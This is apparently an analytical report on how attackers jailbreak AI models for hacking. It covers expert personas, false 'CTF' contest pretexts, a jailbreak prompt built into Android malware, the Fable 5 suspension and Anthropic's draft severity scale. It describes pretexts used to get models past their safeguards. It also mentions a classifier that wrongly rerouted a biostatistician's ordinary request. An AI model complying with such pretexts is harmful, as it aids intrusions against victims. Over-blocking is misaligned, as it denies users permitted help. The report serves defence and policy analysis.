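All the cyber cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on Claude Fable or on Mythos, its more restricted class of models. This is only mildly encouraging, because attackers had little opportunity to use either. The general public can't use Mythos. Fable 5 came out on 9 June 2026 and was then unavailable for almost three weeks, so it was available for only about nine weeks of the nine months the report covers.

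Better evidence for Fable's safeguards comes from the chapter on distillation, the practice of training one model on another's answers. Anthropic says that employees of Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, tried to extract hacking skills from Fable and gave up because the safeguards spoiled the results. They moved to Opus 4.6 and a leading model from another American company because they thought those models had weaker safeguards. If criminals make the same choice, the lack of cases involving Fable could mean that misuse has moved to other models without falling overall.

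### Traces of a pretext

#### Expert personas

Google Threat Intelligence Group saw a group it calls UNC2814 tell Gemini to act as a senior security auditor or a software security expert. UNC2814 added a false story about its research while looking for flaws in TP-Link routers and other devices. Google says attackers often do this but gives no figure.

Google calls the method jailbreaking. An expert persona is a weak sign of a jailbreak, because many honest users tell a model to act as an expert, hoping for a better answer. The false story is a stronger sign. Google doesn't say in its report whether Gemini refused the same questions when they came without the persona or the story.

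Later in the same report, Google writes that in early 2026 attackers had not made a breakthrough in bypassing the "core security logic" of leading models. This isn't evidence that jailbreaks are rare, because the sentence comes from a passage on attacks against companies' own AI systems, where criminals were tampering with the surrounding software instead.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) covers North Korean groups whose members take remote IT jobs under false identities. Microsoft says one group, Coral Sleet, created new malware by jailbreaking an AI model. It doesn't name the model, describe any refusals or say how often this happened. The code samples it published contain emojis and conversational comments, which suggest that AI helped write the code but not that anyone bypassed a safeguard.

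Microsoft also gives examples of prompts that could serve as jailbreaks by claiming a trusted role. In one, a self-described cybersecurity student asks how a common type of networking software works. Almost any model would answer that question no matter who asked it. A count that included prompts like this would be enormous and would consist mostly of students.

#### A contest name in attack traffic

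Sysdig's researchers looked for jailbreaks in the traffic that reaches potential victims. In *How attackers are jailbreaking LLMs with CTF framing*, Clark (2026) describes attacks on several AI applications and an unrelated document converter. Programs normally send a short label identifying themselves when they contact a website, and many of the attackers' labels contained the letters "ctf" and the catalogue number of the flaw under attack.

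CTF stands for capture the flag, a contest in which players break into practice systems. Similar wording also appeared in passwords the attackers created and in the name of an API key. Few people would choose to announce which flaw they were exploiting, so Clark concludes that AI models wrote the tools. He thinks the attackers told the models that the work was for a contest, and the models copied that wording into the code.

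This is fairly good evidence that AI wrote the code, but weaker evidence of a jailbreak. Sysdig never saw the prompts, so it can't tell which models the attackers used or whether those models would have refused a plain request. The attackers may also have added the wording to make AI-based analysis treat their attacks as harmless. Clark warns that it had this effect, although he says it made no difference to how Sysdig classified the traffic.

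Clark traced the pattern to ten internet addresses. Only six used the letters "ctf". The other four used names such as "detector" or "scan", which could just describe a tool. Two of the six sent identical labels to several kinds of target. Clark thinks separate attackers most likely got the same text by giving AI models similar prompts. But models tend to vary their wording, so a shared tool or one person using two addresses seems at least as likely. The ten addresses may therefore belong to far fewer than ten attackers.

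Companies can still use the finding by searching their own records for labels that contain a flaw's catalogue number, which are among the few signs of a possible pretext that a victim can see. But an attacker can remove the label by changing one line of code, so a drop in the number of labels wouldn't show that attackers had stopped using the pretext.

#### One prompt on many phones

PROMPTSPY, Android malware first identified by the security company ESET, presents a different counting problem. It uses Gemini to work out how to operate a phone's screen. The malware's developer wrote the prompt into the program, including the harmless role meant to get past Gemini's safety filters, so every infected phone would send the same attempted jailbreak. If 1,000 phones each sent it 50 times, an analyst could report one jailbreak, 1,000 or 50,000.

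Google Threat Intelligence Group found no apps containing PROMPTSPY in Google's official store and disabled the resources behind the operation. The evidence of an attempted bypass is stronger here than in Sysdig's traffic because the prompt is part of the malware. But Google doesn't say how many phones were infected, so the case counts as one program with an unknown number of victims.

#### Signs of AI without the prompts

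Google also found criminals planning a large campaign around a flaw that the software's maker didn't know about. Their exploit contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, and Google has high confidence that an AI model helped them find the flaw and write the code. Google doesn't believe the model was Gemini, so it had no prompts in its own records to examine. The case can be counted as an AI-assisted attack, but it's unknown whether the criminals used a jailbreak.

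### Missed cases and striking cases

Researchers learned of the Mexican breach, Operation Snowball, the Hermes Agent campaign and the break-ins in Taiwan because the attackers left files exposed. Attackers who protect their files are mostly missing from the record. If attackers expose their files and somebody notices in one campaign out of 20, four discoveries would suggest about 80 campaigns in total, but at one in 200 they would suggest about 800. Nobody has measured this proportion, and not all four cases involved a confirmed jailbreak.

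More cases go unrecorded because people can run open-weight models privately. The number of recorded cases also depends on what providers publish. Claude appears in many of them partly because Anthropic publishes detailed accounts of misuse. A company with a worse misuse problem could have a better reputation if it published nothing.

Some jailbreaks are also easier to detect than others. Someone who tries 40 versions of a prompt leaves a trail of refusals that a provider can notice, while a pretext that works the first time leaves none. The recorded cases may therefore overrepresent clumsy attackers relative to skilled ones.

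Selection for publication, by contrast, makes the typical jailbreak look more dangerous than it is, because providers describe their most unusual cases and security companies have a commercial reason to publicise alarming ones. It doesn't cancel out the missing cases, because those reduce the recorded total. Attackers may well use jailbreaks much more often than the record shows, mostly for dull work such as getting a phishing page to load properly.

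The same operation can also appear in several publications. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 covers one espionage campaign, and Guru and colleagues discuss the same group in their study of banned accounts. Anthropic notes that Microsoft had already described GTG-20006's hotel Wi-Fi attacks under the name CaptiveCrunch. Someone adding up cases from different companies could easily count these operations twice.

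Comparisons between years will also be difficult. Anthropic used the study of 832 accounts to retune its classifiers towards the highest-risk users. If the new classifiers work, the next set of banned accounts will contain a larger share of these users, even if attackers behave as before.

### How someone could estimate a rate

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking some, releasing them, and seeing how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. A similar method could estimate how many intrusions used jailbreaks. Suppose a provider has found 100 intrusions in which attackers jailbroke its model, and outsiders have separately found 20 through exposed files. If five of those 20 are also on the provider's list, the provider found a quarter of the outsiders' cases. If it found a quarter of all cases, there were about 400.

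The method assumes that the two ways of finding attackers are independent, but they probably aren't, because someone careless enough to leave files open may also be easy for a provider to spot. In that case the lists would overlap more than the method assumes, and the true total would be higher than 400. The method would also require companies to share case details, as OpenAI and Unit 42 did over the Hermes Agent campaign.

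A provider could estimate, without outside help, what share of the accounts it had banned for hacking used jailbreaks. It could pick 200 of those accounts at random and check each one for a request that the model first refused and then fulfilled after the user reworded it. If 40 accounts had one, the estimate would be 20%, with a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. To catch pretexts that worked the first time, reviewers could remove the false story and check whether the same version of the model refuses the plain request. The result would apply only to banned accounts, but it would be the first real percentage for jailbreak use among them.

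Anthropic has done a broader review in biology, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions. It found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some could have had harmful uses. Because Anthropic reported the harmless work too, readers can see that the worrying projects were a minority. A similar review of hacking-related activity would need to include security professionals who truthfully tell Claude that their work is authorised.

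## Rating a newly reported jailbreak

A provider that learns of a new jailbreak often has to respond before anyone knows whether attackers will use it. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and they had no agreed scale for rating it. Anthropic has since published a draft scale. Readers can try it on the disputed jailbreak, although they have to guess several of the scores.

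### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Fable 5 was for the general public, and its safeguards passed risky requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers through the Project Glasswing programme. Anyone who got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would therefore have had something close to Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the strongest hacking model in the world.

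Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about this on the night of Thursday 11 June. At least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Officials then spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model.

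At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using either model. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

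#### What each side said

Anthropic says the letter cited national security but gave no details. Most of what outsiders know about the government's reasons comes from unnamed people who spoke to Axios. One official said the administration didn't see other models as national security threats because they fell short of Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking complained of a "lack of seriousness" at Anthropic, and said the government would never have issued the order if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. The government seems to have reacted to the underlying model's power and Anthropic's attitude as well as the jailbreak.

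Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It said the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without a bypass. It did not mention any exploit code.

In fuller results published on 30 June, Anthropic reported that many weaker models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. These are the most important results in the dispute, but Anthropic doesn't say how many attempts each model had or whether the testers told the models where to look. A weak model may find a flaw easily if given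 the right file.

Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that officials had reacted far more strongly than its contents justified. In her view, the researchers had asked questions any defender would ask, and the model had answered as intended. Moussouris works for neither side, but Anthropic gave her the report, so she isn't a reviewer both sides agreed on.

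Neither Amazon's report nor any technical assessment by the government seems to be public. Amazon told Axios that it doesn't share details of its discussions with governments. What the other companies had found is also unclear. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, refers to reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5. Axios says only that those companies called officials.

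If the flaws were already known, Anthropic could publish their catalogue numbers and the weaker models' answers without revealing the jailbreak. Outsiders could then repeat the comparison.

#### How access returned

On 26 June, the government let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick credited "significant progress" in the negotiations. The controls ended on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

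The Resilient Cyber newsletter article *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* says that the government's testers at CAISI verified the 99% figure. Anthropic's announcement is less specific, saying that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the decision to suspend the model over one bypass.

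### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks by how far they get past its classifiers, which block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets answers only to requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one dangerous behaviour, such as writing an exploit for a particular kind of flaw. An attacker could use a single universal jailbreak to find flaws, write malware and move through a network. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* requires a universal jailbreak to produce forbidden answers reliably, whatever the request.

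The company rated every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by the end of June, including Amazon's, as minor. It also said testers had spent thousands of hours on the model before launch without finding a universal jailbreak.

That is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out serious jailbreaks. CNAS, citing Anthropic's documentation, reports that within hours the UK's AISI had built a jailbreak of Fable 5 for single exchanges, and within days had extended it to long tasks by agents. CNAS doesn't call this jailbreak universal, though it uses the word for one that AISI found in GPT-5.5 in six hours. An intruder may care more about whether a jailbreak lasts through a long session than whether it also unlocks unrelated topics.

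### How the draft scale works

Anthropic published the draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in early July, after working on it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

Raters score a jailbreak on four axes. The point ranges in the table come from 新智元's *Anthropic造了套AI越狱「刑法」！你的请求，四种死法* (2026), an article in a Chinese technology publication.

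| Axis | Question | Lowest score | Highest score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take an attacker beyond existing tools? | Weaker models can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large saving of time for experts, with severe consequences | 0–4 |
| Breadth | How many kinds of attack does it work for? | A single flaw | Several areas, such as finding flaws and writing malware | 0–2 |
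| Ease of weaponization | How much work separates the technique from a working attack? | A great deal of manual adjustment | A single prompt | 0–2 |
| Discoverability | How easily can attackers get the technique? | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public, or as easy to find as if it were | 0–2 |

Capability gain depends on whether a jailbreak's output would help an experienced hacker, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill it takes to get the model to cooperate. A jailbreak that requires an expert in AI prompting but produces something a professional hacker couldn't make alone would score high on capability gain and low on ease.

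The quality of the output also affects capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the score falls because the attacker still needs the expertise to pick out those three.

#### Why zero ends the scoring

The rater begins with capability gain. If it is zero, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Without this rule, harmless tricks could get alarming ratings. For example, a public prompt that makes a model explain dozens of hacking techniques already found in textbooks could get full marks for breadth, ease and discoverability, a total of 6 out of 10, even though an attacker would learn nothing new from it.

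*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports examples of Anthropic's ratings. A jailbreak that produces a harmless SQL injection example (an attack that slips commands to a database through an ordinary input field) of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0. A public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

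#### Why the result is a floor

If the jailbreak offers some capability gain, the rater adds up the four scores and converts the total into a level. The rater can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the model has produced something dangerous in its own right, such as details of a new critical flaw in widely used software; the provider has no quick fix; or the jailbreak becomes much more serious when combined with another.

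This stops a company from lowering an embarrassing total afterwards, but the company can still choose low scores at the start. The draft also leaves unclear whether a rater can raise a CJS-0 finding, since the scoring has already stopped by then.

### Log4Shell at three moments

Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, logging software used in a huge number of programs. It became public in December 2021. Anthropic imagines someone jailbreaking a model to find this flaw at different times.

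The model does the same thing in all three versions of the example. In the first two, it is December 2021 and no other tool or model can find Log4Shell. According to 新智元, the level is CJS-4 if an ordinary user stumbles on the jailbreak, and CJS-2 if an expert tester needs elaborate prompts. In the third, it is the present day, every scanner detects the flaw, and the level is CJS-0.

新智元's account doesn't include the boundaries between levels, but these examples give some idea of where they lie. A technique that works on a single flaw scores 0 for breadth, so the ordinary user's jailbreak can score at most 8 points: 4 for capability gain and 2 each for ease and discoverability. Since it is rated CJS-4, that level must start at 8 or below, unless Anthropic used its discretion to raise the rating. The expert's jailbreak, rated CJS-2, would total 4 if it also gets 4 for capability gain but nothing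 for ease or discoverability. A conversion that fits both cases is 1–3 points for low, 4–5 for medium, 6–7 for high and 8–10 for critical, but this is a guess.

### Rating two real cases

The table applies the scale to the Amazon finding and the very long prompt from Operation Snowball. Each has two possible ratings because its capability gain is uncertain.

| Axis | Amazon finding | Operation Snowball's prompt |
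|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0 on Anthropic's tests, or 1 (guess) if the technique also works on harder code | 0 (guess) if other models would have done the work, or 2 (guess) if not |
| Breadth | 1 (guess) | 2 (guess) |
| Ease of weaponization | 1 (guess) | 2 (guess) |
| Discoverability | 1 (guess) | 1 (guess) |
| Total | 0, or 4 | 0, or 7 |
| Level | CJS-0, or about CJS-2 | CJS-0, or about CJS-3 |

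#### The Amazon finding

If weaker models could do everything in Amazon's report, the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't matter. 新智元 also rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and concludes that the scale would have made the suspension unnecessary.

A jailbreak's rating depends on what the rater compares. Anthropic compared the flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon with what weaker models could find in the same code. But an attacker could use the same technique on harder code, where Fable 5 might find flaws that weaker models can't, because it shares its underlying model with Mythos 5. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but doesn't say whether it tested this on harder code or inferred it from Amazon's results. A good test would use the technique on programs with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 can't.

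If Fable 5 found even a few of those flaws, the capability gain would be at least 1 and the other three axes would count. My guesses for those are all in the middle, at 1 point each. The technique might work on many programs, but mostly for one kind of task. It produced one exploit and otherwise a list of flaws, so an attacker would have more work to do. Skilled researchers found it, but the request was apparently simple. With a capability gain of 1, the total is 4. Each of the three guesses could be off by a point in either direction, so the total could be anywhere from 1 to 7, which is a rating from low to high. One point of capability gain could therefore move the finding from no further scoring to a high rating.

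#### Operation Snowball's prompt

Breadth and ease look high for this prompt, since the agent did many kinds of work with very little direction from the operator. Both scores are guesses, because nobody has shown that the agent needed the prompt for any of those tasks. The discoverability score is also a guess, since the attacker left the prompt in an open directory but no one has traced it to a public source.

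The jailbreak's capability gain was probably zero. The agent ran on DeepSeek Flash, and other models that seldom refuse, including GLM-5.3, were already available. An attacker could probably have given one of them the same job without a special prompt. The rating would change if tests showed that DeepSeek Flash refused plain instructions and that the other models couldn't break into a similar network.

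Both jailbreaks would therefore most likely rate CJS-0, although one came from a researcher's test and an attacker had used the other to break into a telecom company. The scale rates what a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, not how much harm was done with it.

### Problems with the scale

#### It doesn't count use by attackers

None of the four axes measures whether attackers are using the jailbreak. Resilient Cyber points out that the security industry made the same mistake with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. For years US federal agencies used CVSS to decide what to fix first, even though the basic score doesn't reflect whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. CISA has since replaced CVSS-based deadlines with a method that takes exploitation into account. Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will exploit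 a flaw within the next 30 days.

Anthropic does count harm elsewhere, including in its risk score for banned accounts. Its plans for responding to jailbreaks also include the example of a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. A rater could raise a jailbreak's level because of such an attack, but the draft doesn't require it.

The score could reasonably leave out whether attackers have used the jailbreak, because a number that combined severity and use would hide both. A jailbreak could have a CJS level and a separate label showing whether anyone had seen attackers using it, much as a software flaw can have a CVSS score and an entry in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws. But usually only the provider can see that use, so the label would depend on providers being willing to publish it.

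#### Totals can hide large differences

Because the scores are added, a high score on one axis can offset a low score on another. A public jailbreak with a small capability gain could score 1 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 7. A secret, narrow technique that is hard to use but gives expert-level help could score 4 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 4. With the guessed boundaries, the first would be rated high and the second only medium.

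That order makes sense for deciding what to deal with today, because the second jailbreak may never become public. But one forum post could add 2 points to its score overnight. Publishing the four scores next to the level would show readers which kind of jailbreak they were dealing with and what would change if it leaked.

#### The baseline moves

A jailbreak's rating can fall without any change to the model or the technique. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from an industry body, notes that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Each rating should therefore measure capability gain against current tools and include the date it was made.

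A jailbreak's rating could go out of date within months. If somebody had fully jailbroken Fable 5 in June and used it to break into lightly defended company networks, the jailbreak might well have scored 3 or 4 for capability gain. By December, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro roughly matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests on such networks and refused nothing, so the same jailbreak could score 0 for the same task. It could still score high for networks that only the newest closed models can get through.

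Other companies' weak safeguards can also lower a jailbreak's rating. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak four leading models reliably for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be jailbroken for under $300, while the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held. The draft counts comparable public models as existing tools, but doesn't say whether that includes what those models do when jailbroken. If it does, a jailbreak of a well-protected model would be rated less serious because attackers could get similar help by jailbreaking a weaker one.

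That would accurately measure what attackers gain, but it would be a poor test of whether a provider's safeguards work, because a CJS-0 jailbreak may still reveal a gap in a classifier that someone could later use for something worse.

#### The company rates itself

Anthropic led the drafting of the scale, and its first obvious use is to judge a finding that cost the company almost three weeks of sales. 新智元 says Anthropic both made the rules and benefits most from them. Resilient Cyber compares the arrangement with software makers running their own system for scoring flaws, and would prefer an outside body to take over. It favours OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, which is developing a broader score for AI vulnerabilities called AIVSS. The article's author discloses being a founding member of that project.

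Other AI developers have this problem too. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* criticizes developers for grading the jailbreaks that outsiders report by opaque rules, and asks them to publish the rules. The CJS draft partly does this, but its most important score, capability gain, still depends on tests that the provider can run privately. A fairer system would give the reporter, the provider and an outside tester the same material, and publish any disagreement between them. Amazon's role in drafting the scale helps a little, because Amazon reported the finding that Anthropic considers minor, but Amazon has also invested in Anthropic.

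### Other ways to rate a jailbreak

CNAS published its own proposal on 26 June, a few days before Anthropic's. It would judge a jailbreak by its universality, its depth, what it unlocks and how many people can obtain or reproduce it. All of these except depth resemble axes on the CJS scale. Depth means whether the jailbreak works for one exchange, a longer conversation or a long task by an agent. Depth matters a great deal for intrusions, where a model may have to comply with dozens of steps in a row, but the CJS scale has no separate score for it. However, CNAS gives no points or levels, so two people using its scheme could easily disagree about the result.

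*Jailbreak Evaluation*, published by 0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, describes a score from 0 to 10 based on how many models and companies a technique affects, how many subjects it works for and how dangerous the output is. A technique that works on five companies' models would rate higher than one that works only on Fable 5. On the CJS scale, the number of vulnerable models doesn't earn points by itself. But 0DIN's three factors don't include the CJS scale's best feature, a comparison with existing tools.

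A count of jailbreaks means very little without some measure of their severity. The title of 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines we already had 11* suggests that the Amazon finding was unremarkable, but eleven jailbreaks that reach only the safety margin would be less worrying than a single universal one.

Resilient Cyber would also like ratings to reflect where a model is deployed, because a jailbroken customer service bot is less dangerous than a jailbroken agent with access to a company's servers. This is good advice for companies installing AI systems, but it is less relevant to attacks like those in Mexico and Operation Snowball, where the attackers connected a model to tools they chose themselves.

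Anthropic called its scale an early draft and asked for comments. A news search found no revised version published since July 2026.

### Choosing a response

Resilient Cyber cites a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, that no finite set of AI safeguards can stop every possible prompt. A provider therefore cannot withdraw its model over every jailbreak, and its response has to depend on the evidence about each one.

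| Response | Evidence it calls for | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Record the finding and change nothing | A repeat of the result, and tests in which weaker models do the same | Someone may later find a worse use for the technique |
| Retrain the classifier | A repeat on the current version of the model, including reworded prompts | The classifier will block more honest users |
| Search past conversations and ban accounts | The technique's wording or other signs of its use, and stored conversations to search | Reviewers have to read customers' conversations |
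| Limit the ability to verified users | Proof that it would greatly help attackers, and that defenders need it too | Some honest users can't prove who they are |
| Suspend the model | A large capability gain that other models don't offer, with no quick fix or with attacks under way | Every user loses access |
| Strengthen likely targets | Knowledge of which systems the unlocked ability threatens | The systems' owners have to act in time |

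Retraining a classifier is the most common choice, but the new classifier can also flag harmless requests from ordinary users. 新智元 describes a Harvard biostatistician who mentioned his profession to Fable 5 and was immediately switched to the weaker Opus 4.8. A provider should therefore measure how many harmless requests a new classifier blocks as well as how many jailbreaks it blocks.

Of these responses, only searching past conversations can show whether attackers have already used the jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for at least 30 days partly for this purpose. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it answers. On Fable 5, the method caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the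 high-priority ones, while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. The team says that since June the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

Even a 1% error rate produces many false alarms when misuse is rare. If 100 conversations out of a million are harmful, the method would catch about 78 of them and wrongly flag about 10,000 others, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. Reviewers who know how a jailbreak works can narrow the search, for example by first checking flagged conversations that share its wording.

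Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary fixes for the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirms their severity, and it is setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock. It has also agreed to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and to share new safeguards for independent testing. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run a permanent process in which they would reproduce each reported jailbreak and try the same task on other companies' models before choosing a response.

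The public evidence on the Amazon finding supports a new classifier and a search of past conversations, but not a suspension of almost three weeks. A pause of a day or two would have been easier to defend, because officials may have feared that the technique would work on harder code and could have used the time to check. To justify the longer suspension, the government would need to show an independent reviewer something that Fable 5 did through the bypass and GPT-5.5 could not do.
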